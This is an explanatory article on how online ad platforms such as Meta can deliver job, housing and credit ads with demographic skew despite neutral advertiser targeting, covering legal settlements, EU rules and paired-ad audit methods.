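# Discrimination in online ad delivery: why rules on advertiser targeting are not enough, and how platforms can be audited and constrained

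## How an ad reaches a person, and where discrimination can enter

Online ad delivery is the process by which a platform such as Facebook, Instagram or Google decides which users see which ads. A newspaper prints the same job notice in every copy, but a social media platform fills each ad slot separately as someone scrolls towards it, so neighbours who open the app at the same minute can see different ads. This does little harm when the ads are for shoes or holidays, but someone who never sees an ad for a job, a flat, a loan or a college course can miss an opportunity without knowing it existed.

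An advertiser chooses who may see an ad, which is called targeting. The platform then chooses which of those people actually see it, which is called delivery. Campaigners first worried about targeting, because an advertiser could use it to deliberately exclude a group. Concern has since shifted to delivery, as Meta acknowledges in *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023). Much of the research deals with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, but the basic design is not unique to Meta. Google also ranks competing ads on a mix of bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*.

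### What the advertiser decides

Suppose a bus company in an American city wants to hire drivers and buys an ad on Facebook. It writes the text, picks a photograph and sets the targeting. Because the ad offers a job, the company must declare it as a job ad, which limits its targeting. Under the rules in Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, it must include all genders and all ages from 18 up, and it cannot target an area with a radius of less than 15 miles. So it targets every adult within 15 miles, say 400,000 people, half of them men and half women.

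The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting. A 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice defines it slightly more narrowly, counting only those who also saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past thirty days (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*).

The company also sets a budget, which is usually too small to show the ad to everyone. If it buys 10,000 showings, at least 390,000 of the 400,000 people will never see the ad. Someone else has to choose who sees it, because the company cannot select people individually.

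The bus company can choose an objective, which is the result it wants to pay for. It can pay for people to see the ad, click on it, or do something further, such as apply. Meta's *Bidding overview* explains that the platform uses this goal to decide who gets the ad, so an advertiser who wants app installs gets people likely to install the app. The bus company chooses clicks, so it has asked the platform to show the ad to people likely to click, whoever they are.

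Targeting and delivery are also becoming harder to separate. *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting*, an undated post by the advertising practitioner Loomer, reports that Advantage+ Audience, Meta's tool for selecting audiences by algorithm, is now on by default for ads in the restricted categories. If so, an employer who doesn't change the setting lets the platform control part of the targeting as well as delivery.

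### What the platform decides

Each time a user is about to reach an ad slot, Meta's system gathers the ads that could go to that user, narrows them down in several ranking stages and enters the remainder in an auction. A team at the company, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, set out this sequence. The whole thing happens while the person scrolls. The ad with the highest total value wins the slot, and Imana and colleagues give the formula:

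total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, here a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to click. Multiplying the two gives what showing the ad once is worth to the advertiser on average, so a $10 bid and a 2% chance of a click give 20 cents. The quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad and whether its language is sensational. Instagram tells its users that the highest bidder does not always win, because total value decides the auction.

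Meta alone determines the estimated action rate and the quality score, but the advertiser has some control over the bid. Meta's *Bid Strategy* allows an advertiser to cap its bid, set a cost per result for Meta to aim for, or require a minimum return on its spending. Within those limits, Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf in each auction. If the advertiser sets no limit, Meta chooses the bid. Imana and colleagues write that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms and that the advertiser sees none of them, which is a little too strong for the bid.

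The one tool that would give an employer some control over who wins is a bid multiplier, which lets an advertiser bid more for one part of its audience than for another. Meta forbids bid multipliers in the special categories, which makes sense as a guard against employers who would bid less for women. But the ban would also stop a bus company from using one to bid more for women after noticing that hardly any were seeing its ad.

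The predictions come from very large models. *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that Meta uses several thousand of the latest graphics processors to train the model behind ad recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. Meta is also bringing the models that run at the moment of delivery up to the scale of large language models (Meta, 2026). A model that predicts who is likely to click can direct bus-driver ads to men without anyone at the company writing a rule to do so, if men have clicked more often on similar ads.

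*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) points out that platforms also avoid showing one person several ads from the same advertiser in quick succession, and may spread an advertiser's budget over time. The predictions change while the ad runs, because views, clicks and complaints feed back into the models.

An ad's actual audience is the people the platform has shown it to by the end of the campaign. This audience can be measured in impressions or reach. An impression is one showing of the ad, so the same person can account for many. Reach is the number of different people who saw it. The audience's makeup can look different depending on the measure. Suppose 500 men see the bus company's ad once each and 100 women see it five times each. Men and women each account for half of the impressions, but men make up five-sixths of the people reached.

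Skew is the difference in demographic make-up between an ad's actual audience and a stated baseline. The baseline may be the eligible audience. If women are 50% of those eligible and 30% of those reached, the skew against them is 20 percentage points. The baseline may also be the audience of a second ad that ran at the same time with the same settings. To interpret a skew figure, readers need to know the baseline and whether the figure counts impressions or people.

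### How neutral targeting can reach only men

Suppose the bus company bids $10 a click and its ad has a quality score of 0.02. The numbers in these examples are invented. In both examples, the eligible audience is half men and half women, and the company has asked to reach all of them.

| Invented example | User | Estimated action rate | Job ad's total value | Best rival ad | Sees the job ad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
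| Prediction | Man | 2% | 0.22 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Prediction | Woman | 1% | 0.12 | 0.15 | No |
| Competition | Man | 1.5% | 0.17 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Competition | Woman | 1.5% | 0.17 | 0.20 | No |

In the prediction example, the platform expects men to click twice as often as women. The job ad scores 10 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.22 for a man and beats the rival. It scores only 10 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.12 for a woman and loses, so no women see it, even though one in a hundred would have clicked.

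A much smaller gap would produce the same outcome. With these bids, the job ad wins whenever the predicted rate is above 1.3%, so it would still win for men at 1.4% and lose for women at 1.2%. Because each auction has only one winner, a small difference in predicted interest can become a large difference in who sees the ad.

The prediction may be wrong. Meta notes that a model trained on unrepresentative data could underestimate a group's interest and so deliver too few ads to it. An accurate prediction may also carry an old inequality forward. Meta gives the example of physics, where women have had fewer role models and may therefore show less interest in physics careers. Removing sex from the model's inputs only partly solves the problem. Meta reported in 2023 that it was removing protected characteristics stated in users' profiles from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads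 in the US and Canada. But the pages people visit and the ads they click can reveal much the same information.

In the competition example, the predicted rate is 1.5% for both men and women, so the job ad always scores 10 × 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.17. Perhaps shops are bidding heavily for women that week, so the best rival ad scores 0.20 for a woman and only 0.15 for a man. The bus company's ad then reaches men but no women, although a bid above $12 would have reached both. Ali and colleagues explain that some users are worth more to advertisers than others, and if those users tend to belong to one protected group, an advertiser with a low budget may miss that group without intending to. This can happen even if the model has no information about sex and its predictions are perfectly accurate.

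In actual auctions, predictions vary from one woman to the next and competing ads change from slot to slot, so an ad would more likely skew towards men than miss women altogether. Prediction and competition can also affect the same ad, reinforcing or offsetting each other, and the company would see only the final split between men and women in its report. One way to intervene is to adjust the bid, as the system Meta built under the 2022 settlement does for housing ads.

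### What the law means by discrimination

Discrimination law covers particular traits, known as protected characteristics. In US federal law these include race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and age; EU law covers sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The list varies by field. Age, for example, is protected in US employment law but not under the federal Fair Housing Act. State laws add many more characteristics, and Meta's list, compiled from major federal and state statutes, has several dozen, including military service, source of income and firearm ownership.

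In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer deliberately keeps a job ad from women. American courts look for intent. Under the European counterpart, direct discrimination, a claimant need only show less favourable treatment based on the characteristic, whatever the motive.

Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A height requirement for a desk job, for example, applies to everyone but excludes more women than men and has nothing to do with the work. The bus company's auctions look more like this than like deliberate exclusion, since one formula applies to every user. But using a model that relies on sex, or on a close proxy for it, may also be disparate treatment.

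Housing, work, credit and education get special treatment in law because so much else in a person's life depends on them. Where people live largely determines which schools and jobs they can reach, credit determines who can buy a home, and qualifications determine which occupations people can enter. These fields also have a long record of exclusion, including in advertising. American newspapers sorted job ads into separate columns for men and women until the Supreme Court upheld a ban on the practice in 1973. The Fair Housing Act covers advertising as well as sales and rentals, and forbids ads that state a preference by race or sex. The reasoning is practical, since people who never hear of a flat are excluded without a landlord having to turn them away. Meta's special categories reflect the same concern and cover housing, jobs and financial products, but not education.

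Not every skew is unlawful. Discrimination is a legal conclusion that depends on the reasons for the skew and who is answerable for it, as well as on the measured skew itself. The factual claim that neutral targeting does not guarantee neutral delivery comes before that legal question. If that claim is true, a regulator who inspects only the bus company's settings will find nothing wrong in either example, even though the women did not see the ad.

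Ali and colleagues recount that when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over its advertising system, the company answered that the department had "no evidence" that delivery played a part in discrimination. Their experiments then found skew in the delivery of real job and housing ads. By January 2023 the company, by then renamed Meta, had conceded that even with seemingly neutral targeting and neutral model inputs, competition between advertisers or differences in people's interests and activity could affect who sees an ad.

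## What rules on advertiser targeting cover, and what they miss

Regulators and civil rights groups started with targeting because discrimination there was easy to see. *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, published by the American news organisation ProPublica in October 2016, gave a clear example. Its reporters bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories and aimed it at house hunters, but used the targeting menu to leave out users whom Facebook had labelled as having a Black, Asian-American or Hispanic "affinity". The ad offered no actual home, since the reporters only wanted to test whether Facebook would accept it, and Facebook approved it in 15 minutes.

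Facebook replied that exclusion had legitimate uses, such as leaving Hispanic users out of an English-language campaign to compare it with a Spanish one. It also said that "ethnic affinity" was not race, which it did not ask its members about. It assigned the label based on the pages and posts they had liked. But a landlord who wants to avoid Black tenants does not need a verified record of race, because a rough guess based on likes will exclude most of the same people.

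Facebook promised to catch discriminatory ads, but a year later ProPublica could still buy housing ads that excluded African Americans, Muslims or people interested in wheelchair ramps. In November 2017 Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg told the Congressional Black Caucus that the company was disabling the option to exclude people by "multicultural affinity", according to Fortune's *Facebook suspends ad targeting that allows for discrimination* (2017). Facebook later removed more than 5,000 other targeting options, according to Axios' *ACLU reaches settlement with Facebook over discriminatory ads* (2019).

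### The 2019 settlement

In March 2019 Facebook settled five legal actions with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Communications Workers of America and several groups of individuals. It paid $5 million and agreed to build a separate portal for housing, employment and credit ads. ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) sets out the rules for that portal:

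- Advertisers could no longer target by gender, age or multicultural affinity, or by any option that appeared to relate to a protected characteristic.
- They could not target by zip code, and any area they chose had to have a radius of at least 15 miles. The plaintiffs had argued that a tightly drawn area could exclude people by race or national origin.
- Facebook had to rebuild its "lookalike" tool, which finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, without using age, gender, religious views, zip code or similar data.

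Facebook also agreed to require advertisers to certify that they complied with anti-discrimination law, to let the plaintiffs test the platform, and to create a page where anyone could search current housing ads, including ads that had not appeared in their feed.

The settlement did not require Facebook to change how it chose which eligible people saw an ad. On that subject, the company promised only to work with academics, civil rights advocates and others to study "unintended biases" in platforms' algorithms. This matched the complaints, which concerned advertisers' ability to include or exclude people by their traits, draw a narrow area on a map, and build a lookalike audience.

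### An audience tool without protected attributes

Facebook called the rebuilt lookalike tool Special Ad Audiences. An advertiser uploaded a list of people, known as the source audience, and Facebook returned a much larger set of users who behaved similarly online. Unlike the old tool, the new one could not use age and gender to judge similarity. The two tools otherwise worked the same way for advertisers, so outsiders could compare them to see what removing age and gender had changed.

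Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They used public voter records from New York and North Carolina, which list each voter's sex and age and, in North Carolina, race, to build source audiences of 10,000 people with a known make-up, such as all women or 60% men. They gave each list to both tools, asked for an audience equal to 1% of the US population, and ran the same bland ad for Google's search engine to each resulting audience. They used Facebook's own reports to find the sex and age of the people who saw the ad.

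Facebook does not report race or political views, so the team had to estimate them. They checked the ad interface's estimate of how many people a new audience could reach, then checked it again after excluding a long list of white voters. In the paper's worked example, the estimate fell from 397,000 to 360,000. The audience therefore contained about 37,000 people from the list, or 46% of the 81,000 people on it who were reachable. The team then did the same with a list of Black voters and compared the two shares.

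| Source audience | Measure | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among those shown the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men among those shown the ad | over 99% | over 95% |
| Black voters | Share of Black list / white list included | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| White voters | Share of white list / Black list included | 42.0% / 16.9% | 35.8% / 10.4% |
| Democrats | Share of Democratic list / Republican list included | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
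| Republicans | Share of Republican list / Democratic list included | 50.0% / 28.1% | 47.0% / 25.0% |

Removing sex from the inputs changed the result by about five percentage points when the source audience was all women. Age hardly changed either. A source list of 18- to 24-year-olds produced an audience with an average age of 21.9 under both tools. For race, the gap between the two lists was slightly wider under the new tool in the comparison shown here, but slightly narrower when the team repeated the test with 20 source lists for each race.

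The figures for sex and age are stronger evidence than those for race. Most people in the new audiences did not appear in the North Carolina records, so the racial estimates describe only a minority of each audience, and Sapiezynski and colleagues call them suggestive. The figures for sex have a different limitation, because they show who saw the ad, which depends on both the tool's choice of audience and the platform's delivery. For instance, when a lookalike audience was built from a half-male list, about 70% of the people who saw the ad were men. But delivery affected the results for both tools, so it cannot easily explain why those results were so similar.

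The team also tried the tool as an employer might, using it to find people similar to Facebook's own staff. They generated every @fb.com email address with two to five letters before the @, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. For a baseline, they used a second list of 11,000 users matched from random American phone numbers. They built a Special Ad audience from each list and ran the same job ad to both at the same time and with the same budget. In the audience modelled on Facebook's staff, 88% of those shown the ad were men, against 54% in the baseline audience. Men aged 25 to 34 alone made up 48%, against 15%. Although the tool ignored sex and age, an employer using it this way would have advertised mostly to young men.

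Sapiezynski and colleagues think Facebook's Special Ad Audiences tool did what an earlier settlement required, but that the requirement was too weak. Meta stopped using the tool for housing ads under its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department.

### Why other data can stand in for sex or race

A proxy is data that carries information about something else. Some proxies are obvious, such as zip code for race in a segregated city, and the 2019 settlement removed several of those. Weak proxies are harder to deal with because they become informative when combined.

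As an invented example, suppose there are twenty independent habits, such as following a certain shop or opening the app at a certain hour, and each is found in 60% of women and 40% of men. Any one habit is weak evidence of a person's sex. But a particular pattern with fourteen of the habits present and six absent is about 26 times as common among women as among men. If half of all users are women, someone with that pattern has a 96% chance of being a woman. Real habits overlap, so twenty of them would reveal less, but large systems can take in hundreds or thousands of signals.

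A lookalike tool finds people who resemble those on a source list. If everyone on the list is a woman, many of the traits they share will be more common among women, so the tool will return mostly women. Deleting the sex column does not prevent this, because the tool does not have to work out anyone's sex to find similar people.

The same mistake can get into law. In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that would have helped companies defend a predictive model against a claim of disparate impact. A company could show that the model's inputs did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected classes and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that their results show why this defense is unsafe. The proposal covered close proxies as well as the protected attributes themselves, but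 an examiner who checked the twenty habits one at a time would find no close proxy among them. Testing the model's output would reveal the problem much sooner.

### How a fully compliant ad can still skew

The problem with Special Ad Audiences was in how the tool chose who was eligible to see an ad. Suppose a regulator fixed this completely by banning all such tools and requiring every job ad to be open to every adult in the area. The bus company already advertises this way. Its ad is open to 400,000 people, half of them women, and its budget covers 10,000 impressions.

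The argument against relying on targeting rules then takes four steps:

1. Targeting rules limit how the advertiser may define the eligible audience.
2. The budget covers only a small part of that audience, so someone must choose who sees the ad.
3. The platform makes that choice through its predictions and its auction, and the targeting rules place no limit on it.
4. The bus company's ad could therefore go to 10,000 men and no women without anyone breaking a targeting rule.

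The conclusion depends on the second step. If the company could afford to reach 320,000 of the 400,000 people, at least 120,000 of them would have to be women, because only 200,000 men are eligible. A large enough budget limits the possible skew. But an ad that reaches fewer people than there are eligible men could in principle reach only men, and most job ads reach far fewer people than that.

This shows only that skew is possible under the rules, but Sapiezynski and colleagues also have some evidence that it happens. They ran different job ads to the same Special Ad audience, which they had built from random phone numbers and expected to be roughly balanced by sex and age. The audience that received the ad for supermarket jobs was 72% women, while the audience that received the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence was 66% men. Ali and colleagues had already found this kind of split in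 their 2019 delivery experiments, which did not use a Special Ad audience.

### What targeting rules still achieve

Targeting rules are still useful, because advertisers did use the old options to exclude people. ProPublica found companies posting job ads that women and older workers could not see. The Communications Workers of America and individual workers filed charges with the federal employment regulator against more than 70 employers, accusing them of excluding older workers, women or both, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices*. The 2019 settlement did not resolve those charges.

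Targeting can also exclude people entirely. Delivery may make a woman less likely to see the bus company's ad, but if the company excludes women, she won't see it whatever the predictions or bids. Rules on targeting are also necessary for any delivery remedy that compares the audience an ad reaches with its eligible audience, as the 2022 settlement does. If an employer could make only men eligible, an ad shown only to men would match its eligible audience.

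Targeting rules are also comparatively easy to enforce, because an advertiser's choices leave a record. CDT's *Joint Statement against X's Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) gives a European example. Campaigners searched the public ad repository of X (formerly Twitter) and found that major brands and public and financial institutions appeared to have targeted people by political opinion, religion, health and sexual orientation. They did this from outside the company, without running an experiment.

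Enforcement has not been complete, however. After the 2019 portal opened, ProPublica continued to find job ads that favoured men or excluded older people.

### The advertiser who wants to correct a skew

Some advertisers ProPublica interviewed were surprised to learn that they were not reaching a diverse audience even when they tried. A ban on targeting by sex rules out one obvious response, which is to run separate campaigns for men and women and spend whatever it takes to reach equal numbers of each.

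For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) advertised information about careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries. They always targeted both men and women, but over 20% more men than women saw the ad. They then tried to run separate campaigns for each sex, using the same design. Facebook refused to approve them because an employment-related ad could not exclude either sex. Tucker told Scientific American (*Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*) that separate campaigns would be a very simple solution if the platforms allowed them.

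The rule does prevent employers from correcting skewed delivery by running separate job ad campaigns for men and women. Lambrecht and Tucker add that US law was unsettled on whether an employer may use targeting to get a job ad to more members of a protected group. But there is a good reason to block these paired campaigns. The campaign for men is a job ad that women cannot see, and viewed alone it is identical to the ads that led to the charges against employers. An employer could also run both campaigns and put nearly all the money into the one for men. To allow honest use of paired campaigns safely, a platform would have to link the two and check how many people each one reached.

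Separate campaigns would also do little to reduce racial skew. Facebook told advertisers the sex and age of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so an employer could not have used its reports to find or correct such a skew.

Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that the platform instead offer advertisers an option to spread impressions equally across groups. This would let a well-meaning employer reach the groups equally while keeping the ban on exclusion. Imana and colleagues have since tested a related idea, splitting an ad's budget between groups.

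### When the platform also does the targeting

Rules on advertisers cover less of ad targeting as advertisers make fewer of the choices. Special Ad Audiences were an early example, in which the employer supplied a list and Facebook selected the people to target. Newer tools can work without a list, and they apparently apply to job, housing and credit ads too, based on Loomer's report about Advantage+ Audience.

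Meta's rules still bar the employer from excluding women. But if the system can look beyond the interests an employer enters, those entries are only suggestions, and an inspector who reads them learns little about who could have seen the ad. A rule would have to apply to the platform to have much effect.

### Whether the European ban reaches delivery

Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, forbids platforms to "present advertisements" to users based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025*, by Zard, Goga and colleagues, quotes the article alongside draft guidance from the board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.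 The draft applies the ban whether the platform or someone else does the profiling. According to Pinsent Masons' *'Rigid' guidelines impact online platform advertising*, the board also takes the view that even a user's explicit consent does not lift the ban.

As worded, the ban can cover ad delivery. A platform that profiles users to predict who will click, and then shows them an ad based on that prediction, is presenting an ad based on profiling. The article does not require the advertiser to have requested the profiling.

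It is harder to say when such a prediction uses special-category data. Zard and colleagues describe three readings. The narrowest covers only explicit choices, such as an advertiser selecting "Christian". A wider one adds criteria that reveal the trait indirectly, such as frequent visits to a church. The widest covers any data that could reveal a sensitive trait, even by accident, and so might rule out all location data. The board leans towards a wide reading, and its draft includes the example of a company inferring religion from visits to places of worship or from food purchases. But a delivery model may favour people who visit a mosque even if neither a person nor the code has labelled them Muslim. Zard and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the ban covers this, and ask the board to treat such opaque targeting as prohibited in principle unless the platform can disclose the criteria.

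The special categories listed in Article 9(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them. A platform could therefore use sex openly to predict who will click on a bus-driver ad without breaching Article 26(3). Other law may still forbid the result. In February 2025, the Dutch human rights institute found under equality law that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminated indirectly by sex.

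Even for race, Article 26(3) restricts the inputs to a decision but sets no standard for the outcome. In that respect it resembles the 2019 rules for lookalike audiences, unless courts read it broadly enough to cover proxies. It also would not address a skew that arises because other advertisers bid more for one group. The act's recitals, which explain its purpose, do recognise the wider problem. They name "discriminatory presentation of advertisements" as a risk of online advertising and call on the largest platforms to assess risks to non-discrimination, including those from their advertising systems (Council of the EU, 2022).

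### Meta's answer

Meta has pointed to its targeting rules when asked about delivery. A spokesperson quoted in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* said that the company restricts targeting for employment, housing and credit ads and offers transparency about them in its Ad Library, a public archive. "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender," the spokesperson said, adding that Meta was still working with outside experts on algorithmic fairness. According to The Intercept (2021), Facebook had also cited changes to its targeting tools when responding to the 2019 delivery experiments.

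The statement about gender responds to the complaints of 2016 to 2018, but the later experiments found skew even with gender targeting switched off. The Ad Library is more relevant because it lets people find ads that the platform never showed them. That helps someone already looking for a flat or a job, but not someone who would have applied only after coming across the ad by chance.

An ad archive is useful for checking delivery only if it reports who saw each ad and who was eligible to see it. The explanations that European users can open from an ad do not fill the gap. Zard and colleagues examined these explanations on YouTube, X, Facebook and Instagram and found that users almost never learn whether the advertiser or the platform chose the criteria. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidance may also discourage platforms from publishing more. According to Lewis Silkin's *EDPB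 guidelines on the DSA/GDPR interplay* (2025), the guidance would limit ad repositories to the information that the Digital Services Act requires, in order to protect personal data.

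## Testing whether the platform causes the skew

Anyone who can buy an ad can test delivery, even if the platform publishes nothing about it and gives no access to its data or code. Researchers call this a black-box audit. It is harder to work out why an ad reached the people it did. If the bus company's ad reaches 55% men, the platform may have favoured men for driving jobs. But more men may have been online that afternoon, or shops may have been bidding heavily to show ads to women. A single campaign report is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

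### The paired-ads method

To separate these explanations, an auditor runs two ads at the same time with the same settings, differing in one feature. The bus company could run its driver ad alongside an ad for an office job at the same firm. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a large audience whose make-up is known, and make all of it eligible for both ads.
2. Give both ads the same budget, bidding strategy and objective, and start and stop them together.
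3. Vary one feature, such as the image, the wording or the employer, and predict in advance which ad will lean towards which group.
4. Count the people each ad reached in each group, work out one group's share for each ad, and subtract.

Suppose women make up 45% of the driver ad's audience and 60% of the office ad's. If more men were online, or rivals were bidding more for women, that should have affected both ads in the same way. The 15-point gap therefore has to come from how the platform treated the ads' different content. The test compares the ads with each other, so it does not matter whether either audience was exactly half women.

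Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, call this the only known method that lets outsiders isolate the delivery algorithm's effect. Earlier studies did not use paired ads. In 2013, for example, Latanya Sweeney found that Google's ad service was more likely to show ads for arrest records with Black names than with white ones. Imana and colleagues argue that such studies could not rule out market effects, and so gave regulators too little evidence to bring a discrimination claim.

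The method cannot detect skew that both ads share. If high prices keep women from seeing job ads of every kind, two job ads may reach equally few women. Finding no difference between paired ads therefore does not show that women see job ads as often as men do.

### Telling a real gap from chance

Two identical ads would rarely reach exactly the same mix of people, so the auditor needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. The usual tool is a z-test for the difference between two proportions:

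z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the women's shares for the two ads, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers counted, and p is the women's share for both ads combined. Suppose women receive 560 of one ad's 1,000 impressions and 500 of the other's 1,000. The shares are 0.56 and 0.50, and the combined share is 0.53. The denominator is √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.002), or about 0.022, so z is 0.06 / 0.022, or about 2.7. If the platform treated the ads alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 7 times in 1,000. Ali and colleagues required a z of at least 2.576, a threshold that chance alone would exceed in 1 test in 100, so this result would count as statistically significant.

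That calculation treats each impression as separate evidence, which is wrong if the same people saw the ad repeatedly. The platform tends to show an ad again to users it considers likely to click, so four impressions to one woman provide little more evidence than one. If everyone saw the ad exactly four times, the 1,000 impressions would represent only 250 people. The shares would still be 56% and 50%, but z would fall to 1.3, well within the range of chance. Counting reach avoids this problem, and Ali and colleagues did so throughout. When an audit reports only impressions, a reader can divide impressions by reach to see how many times the average person saw the ad.

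Running many comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. Eleven job ads make 55 possible pairs, so at a significance threshold of 1 in 100 an auditor would expect about one false alarm in every two such studies. Ali and colleagues therefore repeated their job comparisons at a threshold of about 1 in 5,000, and most of the differences remained significant.

### What the 2019 Facebook experiments ruled out

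Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, changing one thing at a time to narrow down the cause of the skew. They first varied the budget, running the same ad to the same kind of audience with daily limits of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, with several copies at each level. The campaigns with the lowest budgets reached over 55% men, and those with the highest reached under 45%. The pattern held for all US users and for lists of users matched from random phone numbers. Since neither the ad nor the targeting changed, neither could explain the shift.

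They then held the budget fixed and varied the content. One ad promoted bodybuilding and the other cosmetics, and both targeted all US adults. When the ads had no text and a blank picture, and differed only in the website they linked to, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. Adding a headline and text changed little. With the pictures added, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% male and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% female. Rival advertisers could not have caused this difference, because both ads faced the same rivals.

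Two results suggest that users' reactions did not cause the skew. If men had clicked on the first few bodybuilding ads and women had ignored them, the platform could have responded by showing the ads to more men. But the skew was there from the start, before many people had a chance to react. And when the team swapped the two pictures about six and a half hours into a campaign, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before.

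A further test removed human reactions almost entirely. The team chose five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. People saw a plain white square, but software could still read the original image data in the file. The team ran these copies alongside the visible originals and five truly blank images, all with the same text and link. Among all US users, the audience was 58% men for ads with the masculine pictures and 44% men for ads with the feminine ones. Among users matched from phone numbers, the figures were 43% and 39%. The invisible copies reached about the same mix of men and women as the visible originals.

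People could not have responded differently to white squares that looked identical, so software must have been analyzing the images and steering the ads based on their content. The team used Facebook's reach setting in this test because the click setting boosted the contrast and made the hidden pictures visible. The steering therefore occurred even though the advertiser had not asked for clicks. The experiment does not show how the software learned to connect pictures with men or women, or whether its predictions about their interests were right.

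### The job and housing ads

Skew matters little for cosmetics, so Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job, linking each ad to real listings. They made five versions of the ad for each job, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no people. All the ads ran for 24 hours to the same audience with the same bidding strategy.

| Job advertised | Share by sex | Estimated share by race |
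|---|---|---|
| Lumber work | 90% men | 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women | not among the headline figures |
| Taxi driver | not among the headline figures | 75% Black |
| Janitor | over 65% women | over 75% Black |

Competition from other advertisers cannot explain these differences, because a user eligible for the lumber ad was equally eligible for the taxi ad. Nor can the people pictured, since the ads for each job showed the same range of people. But the headline, text, picture and link all changed from one job to the next, so the test does not show which mattered most.

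The housing ads offered homes to rent or buy, from run-down to luxury. The audience was an estimated 27% white for luxury rentals and 49% white for cheap houses to buy. There was little skew by sex. At the same time, the team ran a plain ad for Google's search engine, and its audience had about the same racial make-up as that of the luxury rentals. The ad for cheap houses was therefore skewed relative to the plain ad, even though its audience was closer to an even split than that of the luxury rentals.

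These results cover only the ads the team bought. Ali and colleagues claim that skew this strong in a small set of ads probably affects real advertisers too, but they do not claim that every lumber ad reaches mostly white men. The experiments did not control for differences in people's qualifications.

### Price or prediction

Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the male skew of their science-careers ad to the higher price of reaching younger women, for whom many advertisers compete. The Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian university centre that summarised the study, identifies women aged 25 to 34 as the most sought-after group.

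The click figures offer limited support for this. Ali and colleagues report that women clicked on the science ad more often than men did, so if the platform had been following predicted clicks alone, women should have seen more of the ad. However, when ad slots for women are expensive, an ad wins them only for the women most likely to click. The women who see the ad will therefore click more often than women in general would.

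The budget experiment provides a better test. If women cost more to reach, a larger budget should bring in more of them, and it did. But this does not fully isolate the effect of rival bids. When an ad is set to optimize for clicks, its budget goes to the cheapest clicks first, and a click from a man can be cheap because few other advertisers are bidding for him or because the model predicts that he is likely to click.

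Price alone cannot explain why the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads reached different audiences. The ads had equal budgets and the same rivals, so price would have pushed both towards the same sex, but they skewed in opposite directions. The evidence therefore supports both causes. Predictions make one ad's audience differ from another's, while prices can shift the audiences of all ads together. Comparing paired ads measures the effect of predictions well but mostly misses the effect of prices. To measure that, auditors need to vary the budget or compare the people who saw an ad with those eligible to see it.

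### Tests since 2019, and on other platforms

The clearest comparison between platforms comes from *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), also by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann. They ran ads for driving jobs at Domino's and Instacart on both Facebook and LinkedIn, using gender-neutral text and pictures. The jobs have similar requirements, but the ratio of men to women among drivers differs greatly between the two companies. They found a statistically significant skew by sex in Facebook's delivery but not in LinkedIn's.

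This suggests that skew depends on how a platform builds its system, and that job ads can be delivered without it. But one pair of ads cannot show that LinkedIn's delivery is free of skew in general. A test can also miss a small skew, and people may use the two sites differently. The study compared impressions, so its margins of error are too narrow if many people saw an ad more than once.

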